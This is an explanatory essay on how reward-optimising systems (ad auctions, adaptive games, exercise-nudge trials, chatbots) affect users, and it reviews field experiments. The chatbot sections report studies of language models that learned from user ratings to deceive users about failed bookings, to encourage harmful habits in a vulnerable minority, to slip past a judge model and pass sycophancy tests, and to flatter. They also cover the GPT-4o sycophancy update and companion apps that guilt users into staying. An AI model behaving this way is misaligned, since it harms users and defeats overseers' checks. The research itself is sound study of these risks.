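Suppose 30% of the posts on a network are angry because authors have learned that anger gets attention, and the ranking raises the angry share of each person's feed to 45%. Switching one person to a chronological feed would lower their share to 30%. If everyone switched, authors would gain less from anger, and the share of angry posts might fall to 15%. An experiment on individuals would find a drop of 15 percentage points, half the effect of changing the whole network. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them.

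Small experiments can also overestimate how well a new ranking would work. People whose posts lost attention might find other ways to provoke readers, and a design that worked for a few thousand users could fail once everyone was trying to exploit it. Measuring this would require changing the feed for everyone in whole communities, including those who write the posts, and the communities would need to have little contact with each other. A browser extension can rearrange what its users read, but it can't change who sees their posts, so on most large platforms only the company could run such an experiment.

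## Field experiments on purchases and exercise

Clicks and time spent are ambiguous evidence of whether an agent has served its user, but purchases and exercise are easier to interpret. A shop profits from a sale even if the customer would have been better off keeping the money, so their interests often diverge. People who turn on a step counter usually want to walk more, so an agent rewarded for steps is mostly working towards the user's goal. Researchers have run large field experiments with both kinds of reward.

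### How an auction picks the advertisement

Advertising networks sell space by auction and weight each bid by the chance of a click. In the earlier example, a bid of 50p per click with a 5% chance therefore beat one of £2 with a 1% chance. Burr and colleagues write that Google's network accounts for the chance of a click through a "quality score", which draws on thousands of signals about the user.

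In a common version of the auction, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. The runner-up's bid was worth 2p on average (1% of £2), so the winner pays $2/0.05 = 40$p per click instead of 50p. If the same advertisement had a 10% chance of a click, the winner would pay 20p. Advertisers therefore save money by making advertisements that get clicks and by aiming them at people likely to respond.

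The advertising platform does some of the targeting for advertisers, because its auction tends to show each advertisement to people who will probably click on it. This makes it hard to use the platform to test whether one message persuades people better than another.

### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether people respond more to advertisements written for their personality. It used real campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people.

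Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers had a database that linked millions of users' Likes to their scores on a 100-question personality test. They picked ten Likes typical of each end of a trait, such as "Stargate" and "Computers" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. They then showed each group advertisements that matched its personality and advertisements that didn't.

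| Product | Trait | People reached | Clicks on matched advertisements | Purchases or installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | extraversion | 3,129,993 | no difference | 54% more |
| Crossword app | openness to experience | 84,176 | 38% more | 31% more |
| Puzzle game | introversion | 534,250 | 30% more | 15% more |

The paper's summary lists "up to 40% more clicks" and up to 50% more purchases, but these figures come from different campaigns. The beauty campaign produced the 50% increase in purchases but had no effect on clicks.

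The percentages also don't show how rare purchases were. The beauty campaign led to 390 purchases in total. Matched advertisements produced about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached, and mismatched ones about 10, so the retailer gained one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 people who saw a matched advertisement. Even this small effect was worthwhile for the retailer, which spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched messages, compared with £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

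The beauty campaign also shows how much the choice of reward matters. An agent rewarded for clicks would not have learned to match advertisements to personality, because matched and mismatched advertisements had the same click rate, 0.33%. An agent rewarded for sales would have learned to match them, even if it had no concept of personality and only detected that people who liked "Stargate" bought more after seeing certain pictures.

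In the crossword campaign, matching the advertisement to personality increased installations in only one of the two groups. People low in openness, who tend to prefer the familiar, installed the app in 0.96% of cases after seeing the advertisement written for them and 0.41% after seeing the other one. For people high in openness, the corresponding rates were 0.48% and 0.53%, a difference that could easily be chance.

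The puzzle-game campaign was a weaker test because it had only one audience, people who already played similar games and whose Likes suggested introversion. The company's usual advertisement promised "intense action", while the new one offered a puzzle to relax with after a hard day. The campaign alone couldn't rule out that the new message was simply better for everyone, though Matz and colleagues report further evidence that it wasn't.

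Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they judged each person's personality by a single Like. But they also chose the Likes with the most extreme average scores, so the effect could be smaller for people with more ordinary personalities. They didn't measure whether buyers in any of the campaigns were happy with their purchases. Some of the extra buyers may have learned about a product they wanted, and others may have later regretted buying it.

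### Whether matching caused the sales

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns weren't randomised experiments. Facebook's software chose who in each audience saw which advertisement, based on predictions of who would respond. The same person could also see both kinds. Sales might therefore have differed because the advertisements reached different people.

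Braun and Schwartz (2021) show that this problem can reverse a result. Suppose there are two types of user, eager and reluctant, and both respond better to advertisement A than to advertisement B:

| | Advertisement A | Advertisement B |
|---|---|---|
| Response of eager users | 4% | 3% |
| Response of reluctant users | 1.5% | 1% |
| Share of viewers who are eager | 20% | 80% |
| Overall response | 2.0% | 2.6% |

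These figures are invented. B appears to win only because the platform sent it mostly to eager users. An advertiser who sees only the last row can't detect the mistake.

Matz and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Eckles et al* that the platform's optimisation could threaten field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The beauty campaign helps their case, because each advertisement did better with the group it was written for, introverts or extraverts. If Facebook had simply sent one advertisement to better customers, that advertisement should have done better with both groups. To produce the observed result, Facebook's software would have had to find the better customers for one advertisement among introverts and for the other among extraverts.

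That is less likely but still possible, since the software selects people who suit each advertisement. Delivery in the crossword campaign was also very uneven. The advertisement for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and 8,926 in the other. Audience sizes or prices might explain the gap, but a randomised experiment would normally have avoided it.

Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) made a different criticism in *Psychological targeting*. They compared click rates, found that matching had worked in only two of five comparisons, and attributed the results to better advertisements instead. This is a fair objection to the claim about clicks, but it applies less to purchases, where the beauty campaign had its clearest effect.

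Running the campaigns again with the platform's own testing tools might not settle the matter. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) summarises a study that found the same uneven delivery in a real A/B test on an advertising platform. According to the article, advertisers can keep using these tests to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings, but they shouldn't assume that the winner is more persuasive. This distinction matters more to researchers than to the company, which earns the same amount whether it changed people's minds or found people who were already going to buy.

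Targeting also used to require someone to write a separate message for each type of person, but language models have made this easy. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total. Messages that ChatGPT had adapted to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised messages.

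Telling people that a message is targeted may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested a pop-up warning that appeared when a political message fitted the reader's personality suspiciously well. The targeted messages kept their persuasive advantage despite the warning. Earlier research had found that people could learn to detect such messages, but hadn't measured whether detecting them made people harder to persuade.

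*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes the results of other studies of targeted political messages as "more muted and conditional". One reason may be that targeting can help only if people respond differently to the same message, an assumption that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes is disputed. If one message works best for everybody, an agent that knows each person's character has no advantage over one that shows everybody that message.

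### Games that adapt to keep people playing

Software can change a game itself as well as the messages players see. With adaptive difficulty, the software estimates how a player is doing and makes the next level easier or harder. A player who has failed five times may get a slightly easier sixth attempt, usually without being told. This can make the game more enjoyable, and it can also keep someone playing who was about to stop.

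In 2017, Su Xue and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts described a system that adjusts a game's difficulty to keep people playing longer. They represented a player's progress as a series of states, each defined by the level and the number of attempts so far. From each state, the player might win, fail and try again, or quit. The system set the difficulty of each state to maximise expected play over the whole game. They reported that it raised engagement by up to 9% and had no clear effect on spending. The company tested its own product, and people may play longer without enjoying the game more.

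Games can also influence players through matchmaking, which decides who plays against whom. Most systems try to pair people of equal skill. In the same year, Zhengxing Chen and colleagues, some of them also at Electronic Arts, proposed instead choosing the pairs that make players least likely to quit.

An invented example shows why the two can differ. Ana has lost several games in a row. She will quit with a probability of 6% if she loses again and 2% if she wins. Ben has been winning, and will quit with a probability of 3% if he loses and 2.5% if he wins. If they are equally good and play each other, the expected number of players who quit is

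$$0.5\,(0.06 + 0.025) + 0.5\,(0.02 + 0.03) = 0.0675$$

If Ana is good enough to win 90% of the time, this falls to 0.0535. The system would therefore do better to match Ana with a weaker opponent who can tolerate a loss, and it doesn't need to alter the game to do so. But if players believe that the system matches them with equal opponents, they will draw the wrong conclusions about their own skill from the results, which would be deception in Burr and colleagues' terms.

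Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on records from a real game, so their results don't show how it would affect actual players or their spending.

### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night use

A company can also put a health message into a system whose main reward is engagement. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night viewing. The platform recorded celebrities encouraging people to go to bed. For a week, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users.

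Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall platform use rose by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the company stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that, before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got too little evidence of its error to change its policy. The promoted videos provided that evidence during the campaign. Afterwards, the recommender showed these users more celebrity content because it had learned that they would watch it.

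In the language of bandit algorithms, the campaign forced the recommender to explore. Suppose the recommender estimated that a user would finish 5% of celebrity videos, when the true figure was 30%. If it showed one a week, the error would take months to detect. If the campaign showed 35 in a week, the user would finish about 10 of them, compared with the estimate of about 2.

Because the campaign was randomly assigned, it clearly caused the increase. The evidence for the explanation is less direct, though Luo and colleagues could see in the platform's records that later recommendations gave more weight to related content. Some of the lasting increase might also be habit, which Allcott and colleagues found in their phone experiment. If the recommender applied what it had learned to everyone, it would also have changed the comparison group's feeds, which would probably make the measured effect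 too small.

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between content and users, but whether it was better depends on whose judgement counts. The users watched more, but the company ran the campaign because it thought that watching videos at 3 a.m. was bad for them. Burr and colleagues suggest adding negative feedback to such systems. That is difficult here because a reminder meant to reduce viewing is also a video, and an agent rewarded for engagement will learn from it as it would from any other video.

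### Randomising every prompt

An exercise app repeatedly decides whether to send a person a message. In a micro-randomised trial, the app makes each decision at random, so researchers can compare what people did just after receiving a message with what they did at times when they could have received one but didn't. Each person provides dozens or hundreds of these comparisons, whereas in an ordinary trial each person stays in one group throughout.

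HeartSteps, an early field experiment on exercise published by Predrag Klasnja and colleagues in 2019, followed 44 inactive adults over 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app sent nothing with probability 0.4, suggested a walk with probability 0.3 or suggested a break from sitting with probability 0.3. The trial could therefore include up to $44 \times 42 \times 5 = 9{,}240$ decisions. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reviews its design along with others.

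Klasnja and colleagues counted steps in the half hour after each decision. On average, a suggestion added about 35 steps to the usual 253, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. At the start of the trial a suggestion added 167 steps, but the effect faded over the six weeks. Suggestions to walk worked better than suggestions to stop sitting, which had no detectable effect.

The method measures short-term effects well, but someone who takes a walk at noon because of a message may skip the walk they would have taken at six. Adding up the effects measured in each half hour would then exaggerate the benefit. Trials that compare whole days or weeks avoid this problem.

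Randomising also gives a learning agent better data. If an app sends suggestions mainly when people are about to walk anyway, the suggestions will look effective even if they do nothing. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) sets out plans for a trial called ADAPT, in which the app begins by sending each suggestion with a probability of 0.5.

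A later version of HeartSteps used reinforcement learning to decide when to send suggestions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that the first eight users averaged 125 more steps (about 43%) in the half hour after each decision than in their first week, when they received no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. But the pilot had no comparison group, so better weather or the excitement of joining a study could have produced some of the increase.

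### Messages for people with diabetes

In a 26-week trial, Elad Yom-Tov and colleagues gave 27 people with type 2 diabetes either a fixed weekly reminder or daily messages chosen by reinforcement learning. The messages could praise a person's progress, compare them favourably with others or warn them about falling behind, and the agent learned which kind worked for whom. The people with personalised messages became more active and walked faster, and their blood sugar improved more than that of those who got the weekly reminder. *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016), an early account, describes the study as small-scale, and with 27 people its results could easily depend on a few individuals.

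The agent's reward was the user's minutes of activity on one day divided by their minutes on the day before. Someone who walks for 30 minutes every day always scores 1. Someone who alternates between 30 minutes and 10 scores 3 on the longer days and 1/3 on the shorter ones, averaging 1.67 despite walking a third less. An agent that maximised this average over a long period could therefore get more reward by making people's activity erratic. Nothing suggests that this agent did so, but the example shows that reward and utility can diverge even when the designers and the user want the same thing.

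### Google's trial with Fitbit users

PEARL, the trial that Lee and colleagues ran at Google in 2024, was much larger. It enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, one group got no messages and the other three got one message a day from the same collection:

- The random group got messages chosen at random.
- The fixed group got messages chosen by a rule based on a survey they had completed at the start. Someone who reported difficulty with planning, for example, got more messages about planning.
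- The adaptive group got messages chosen by a learning agent.

The agent was a bandit algorithm with 12 possible actions, each pairing one of six message themes with a delivery time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. It had data on each person's age, weight, survey answers, recent steps and reactions to earlier messages. Each day, with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, it took the action it estimated to be best, and otherwise it chose at random to keep learning. Its reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours from their usual level before the study. Because this baseline was fixed, the agent couldn't gain reward from an erratic pattern of steps, as it could have with Yom-Tov and colleagues' measure.

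The analysis covered 7,711 people, who averaged 5,618 steps a day before the trial.

| Group | Daily steps, month 1 | Daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random messages | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed rule | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learning agent | 6,282 | 6,096 |

The group with no messages started slightly above this average and gained about 385 steps in the first month. Spring may have helped, and people who join a study after an unusually inactive month tend to return to their normal level. Without this group, the whole rise of about 680 steps in the agent's group would have seemed to be the agent's effect. *Bloom* (2025) reports a similar case from a four-week study of an exercise app with a language model. Participants exercised about 13 minutes a day more than before, but the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to show whether the language model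 had helped.

After adjustment for small initial differences, the learning agent's group gained 296 more steps than the group without messages in the first month and 210 more in the second, the latter being about two minutes of walking. The random and fixed messages had no significant effect in either month. So messages written by behavioural experts did little by themselves, and a rule based on the difficulties people reported didn't improve them.

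Lee and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule failed because it couldn't adapt to people's circumstances. It sent many messages about opportunities in people's surroundings, which often assumed there were stairs or pavements nearby. Users disliked these messages most. The agent learned to send more messages about what people were able to do, which users rated highly, although the ratings had little weight in its decisions. It also learned that messages sent later in the day worked better.

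The evidence for the agent's advantage is weaker in the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test. None of their four planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The agent's lead over random messages fell from 218 steps to 147, a lead that chance could explain. Its lead over the group with no messages was significant, but this wasn't one of the planned comparisons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the main result was not significant and that the effects may not last. A medical journal accepted a version by Lee, Hegde and colleagues in August 2026. Its abstract doesn't mention that the main result was not significant and says only that "long-term retention remains a challenge".

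How fast the effect fades is uncertain. Two monthly averages are too few to establish a trend, and in a model of the daily data, the agent's lead over random messages did not clearly decline over 60 days. If the lead kept shrinking by a third each month, it would be about 30 steps by the sixth month.

The analysis also left out people who hadn't worn their trackers enough during the trial or who turned out to be too active to qualify. It kept 55% of the people assigned to no messages and 59% of those assigned to the agent. If the messages persuaded some less active people to keep wearing their trackers, the groups were no longer strictly comparable, though this would probably make the agent look worse. 86% of the people analysed were women, so the results may not apply as well to men.

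Participants' opinions of the messages call for similar caution. In the exit survey, 78% of the agent's group said they would recommend the messages to friends, compared with 74% of the random group. But 49% of the group that had received no messages also said they would recommend them.

A large study doesn't necessarily show whether learning helps. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that 84,764 users of the Healthy 365 app who got personalised daily messages walked 6.17% more over 12 weeks than users who got none. The study had no group that got random messages, so it can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of a daily reminder. People who opened three or more messages averaged 4,445 steps a day, compared with 2,491 for those who opened none, but this may only mean that active people are more interested in messages about activity.

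In another study, which enrolled 1,075 people between 2016 and 2018, one plain prompt a day worked as well as a prompt to stand after an hour of sitting, according to MobiHealthNews. PEARL found no clear benefit from plain daily prompts, so the results conflict on whether prompts work without being adapted. The earlier study's participants, at 2,914 steps a day, were much less active than PEARL's and may have had more room to improve.

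### Whether steps measure health

Lee and colleagues argue that an extra 200 to 300 steps a day could improve people's health if they kept it up, since studies link even modest increases to lower risks of heart disease and early death. But part of this link may exist because healthy people find it easier to walk. An effect that lasts two months may also have little influence on a disease that takes decades to develop.

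A step counter also fails to measure much of the benefit of exercise. It counts steps in a slow shuffle around the kitchen the same as steps in a brisk walk, and records almost nothing for swimming or lifting weights. An agent rewarded for steps would learn to recommend a walk to someone who would benefit more from the gym, and might do the same for someone with an injured knee. Some trials therefore measure something closer to health. NudgeRank's evaluation included minutes of moderate to vigorous activity, which rose by 7.61%. A trial with 220 heart patients, included in Lee and colleagues' review, measured fitness by how far people could walk in six minutes.

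Steps are still a much better proxy for health than purchases are for customers' satisfaction. The agent generally earns its reward only when people move, and most of them joined because they wanted to move. The main danger is that the agent will neglect whatever the step counter doesn't record.

### How large nudges are in general

Lee and colleagues' review of earlier exercise trials found samples of 13 to 220 people, with a median below 100. Trials this small can detect only very large effects. PEARL had almost 2,000 people per group, and its estimates had a standard error of about 80 steps. With 50 per group, it would have been about 500, and only a difference of nearly 1,000 steps, more than four times what PEARL found, would have been statistically significant. If a small trial finds a statistically significant effect, its estimate of that effect is therefore probably too large.

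The same problem affects research on nudges in general. In a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider small to medium. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

Suppose the true effect of a nudge is 0.05 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people per group. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so a positive result is significant only if the measured effect exceeds about 0.39. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least 7.8 times the true effect, and averaging them won't remove the bias.

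Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later in 2022 with methods that estimate how many results are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The title of their letter, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", overstates this result. The individual effects varied widely, so some nudges probably work well even if the average is close to zero. The correction also depends on assumptions about which results went unpublished, and nobody can check these directly.

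Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided this difficulty by getting complete records from two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research for governments in the United States. Their 2022 paper covers 126 randomised trials, including those that failed, with 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

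The government trials mostly changed letters, emails and text messages, which has less effect than changing a default. For ordinary messages, though, 1.4 points is probably the most trustworthy of these averages. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review of Nudge Research Using VOSviewer* (Jia and Mustafa, 2022) cites a quantitative review that found 62% of nudges to be statistically significant, and treats this as a sign of the method's limits. That figure is harder to interpret than the 1.4-point average, because the share of trials that succeed doesn't show how large the effects are, and it rises if failed trials go unpublished.

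PEARL's results are in line with the lower estimates. In the second month, the agent outperformed no messages by about 0.10 standard deviations and random messages by about 0.07.

The average effect of nudges can still underestimate what a learning agent could do, because the agent can learn which nudges work best and use those. Suppose 12 kinds of message have true effects that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Messages picked at random would have no effect on average, but the best of the 12 would typically have an effect of about 0.16. An agent with enough users can find that message, and may do better still if different people respond to different ones. A company that tests thousands of variations on millions of people has far more to choose from than PEARL's agent did. In PEARL, random messages had little effect and the agent did somewhat better, as expected, but by the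 second month the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

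## Chatbots trained on user approval

PEARL's agent had 12 actions, and people had written every message it could send, whereas a chatbot writes its own messages. In their 2018 framework, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman assumed that users could not converse with such agents, but the expected-utility formula still works when users can. For a chatbot, the action is a reply, and the reward may be a thumbs-up, a longer conversation or a sale.

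A chatbot has many more actions to choose from than a recommender. A recommender that picks and orders ten titles from a million can produce about $10^{60}$ different lists. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 words, though nearly all are gibberish. No agent could estimate the value of each by trying it, as a bandit algorithm does with five front pages. Training therefore starts from a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which word is likely to come next. Reinforcement learning then makes the model produce more of the kinds of reply that earn reward. Human writing is full of flattery, excuses and sales talk, so the model can already produce them before reinforcement learning begins.

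Both the chatbot and the user can also learn more through conversation. A recommender might need months of clicks to infer that someone is short of money, but a chatbot's user may mention it. The user can ask why the chatbot recommends a product or whether the company earns a commission on it, though how far the user can trust the answer depends on what the chatbot was rewarded for in training.

A rating records the user's judgement, so it seems to be better evidence than a click. But people usually rate a reply before they have acted on it.

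### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model would learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training already made it behave well in nearly all the test situations. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

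The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as drugs or violence | support for giving in | to encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | no mention of the error | to claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the trip |
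| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | a pleasant later conversation, which is likelier if they try it | to leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the model could first produce them only through random variation in its own writing. This can happen so fast because training uses only a selected few of the conversations. According to a later description of the method, each round produced 160 conversations, and training used the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest. If just one conversation encourages a drug habit but its rating is among the ten highest, it makes up a tenth of the good examples in that round.

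The false claim of a successful booking is deception in the 2018 framework, but encouraging a drug habit is harder to classify. The user keeps every option, may believe nothing false about drugs, and gets the answer they hoped for, so it looks like a trade if judged by the rating alone. However, the user gives that rating before the harm occurs.

### When 2% of users are vulnerable

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for conversations about addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with mostly sensible users, who rated good advice highly. Only a minority, whom they call "gameable", still rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage those habits in them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

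An invented example shows why so few are enough. Suppose sensible users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while gameable users approve of good advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. With 2% gameable users, the approval rates are:

- 78.8% if everyone gets good advice;
- 11.6% if everyone gets encouragement;
- 80.2% if only the gameable users get encouragement.

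Once the model can tell gameable users from the others, encouraging only the gameable ones increases its reward, however few they are. If it couldn't tell them apart, encouragement would increase its reward only if more than half of all users were gameable.

The model could distinguish gameable users from the others by using background notes about each user. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. This made them easier to identify, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information about real users.

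### Safety training and judge models

A company that found this problem could add more safety training or remove harmful conversations from the data, and Williams and colleagues tried both. For the safety training, they mixed in examples from two public collections of good and bad replies. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

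For the second, another language model acted as a judge, reading each conversation and vetoing the harmful ones regardless of the user's rating. This often helped, but no version of it worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the judge was much worse at recognising this. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

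Testing the finished model might not reveal the problem either. Training on user ratings often left scores unchanged on the standard tests for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful replies. Extra safety training improved the scores without removing the harm in the therapy conversations, so it could give a company false confidence.

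Williams and colleagues also let a model trained in this way write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence about intent. Still, an inspector looking for openly selfish reasoning would rarely find any.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and their ratings followed instructions that the researchers had written. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since only a few real users would have to behave like the simulated ones. This is a good reply to the objection that most people wouldn't reward bad advice, but it is less convincing about how easily a chatbot could find the few who would. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues provide some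 evidence from real people. They found in 2024 that training on human approval made a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

### Follow-up studies on other models

The two model families that Williams and colleagues tested, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, date from 2024 and are now old. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings for 11 models, none of them newer than the original models. Half of its simulated users were gameable, so it doesn't retest the 2% result.

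Its main finding is that a bigger model isn't reliably safer. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings. The therapy prompt cast the model as a life coach and described the user's character, whereas in the other two settings the model had to infer from the user's writing who would reward a bad answer. Larger models may be better at this inference. The study tested only 11 models, the largest of modest size, so the pattern may not extend to the systems people use now.

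Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares several replies to the same message. It mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write, so a well-behaved model has fewer harmful replies to learn from. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, which makes it easier for a rare harmful reply to spread.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The model then learned from the winning message. A stronger model checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

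In one version of the results, harmful content increased after training in nine of the ten comparisons, but most rates were low. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more per thousand products. The rate of made-up or distorted facts in its social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, that rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so rewarding popularity doesn't always produce more falsehoods.

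The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Under one method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% although simulated customers hardly preferred its new pitches to the old ones, which suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded customers. El and Zou also tested part of the result with real people, who shared the simulated customers' preference for the trained Llama's pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, though this doesn't show that they liked the falsehoods.

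### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with a similar reward. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer OpenAI account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

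OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.75. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and ratings have a weight of 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.66. If both have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.675. These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

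OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, but none tested specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The A/B test measured things such as ratings, preferences and usage. This was much the same evidence that had pushed the model towards flattery, so the test was unlikely to reveal the mistake.

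OpenAI is describing its own error here, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, and OpenAI doesn't report the effect of removing each one. The case supports the claim that rewarding approval can produce flattery in a deployed system, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

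Unlike the behaviour in the 2% experiment, the flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. If the model had flattered only a small, vulnerable group, most users would have had nothing to complain about. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with recommenders, this discourages advice that people later regret, but it can also reward the chatbot for changing what satisfies them. The result depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.

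### How flattery affects people

Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users reward agreeable answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

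Some of these people may have been in the right, but each was randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, so both groups should have been right about equally often. The difference in their confidence therefore came from the chatbot's manner. The experiment with real conflicts can't show which group had the more accurate view.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions. In experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable one more and considered it unbiased. During training, users who believe that flattery is impartial have no reason to rate it lower.

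Neither study followed people for long, so the studies show an immediate change in judgement but not lasting reliance. Wanting to use a chatbot again also does not mean that a person cannot manage without it.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

If a chatbot is rewarded for longer conversations, the most valuable moment to influence a user is when they say goodbye. "Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes from six popular companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. Roughly two in five replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One app, designed for well-being, used none, so a companion app can work without these tactics.

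In controlled chats with American adults, these replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is smaller than it sounds because most people normally do very little at that point. They stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Tactics that people found manipulative also made them more inclined to give up the app. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the potato-chip eater, a company that pushes engagement too far risks losing the user.

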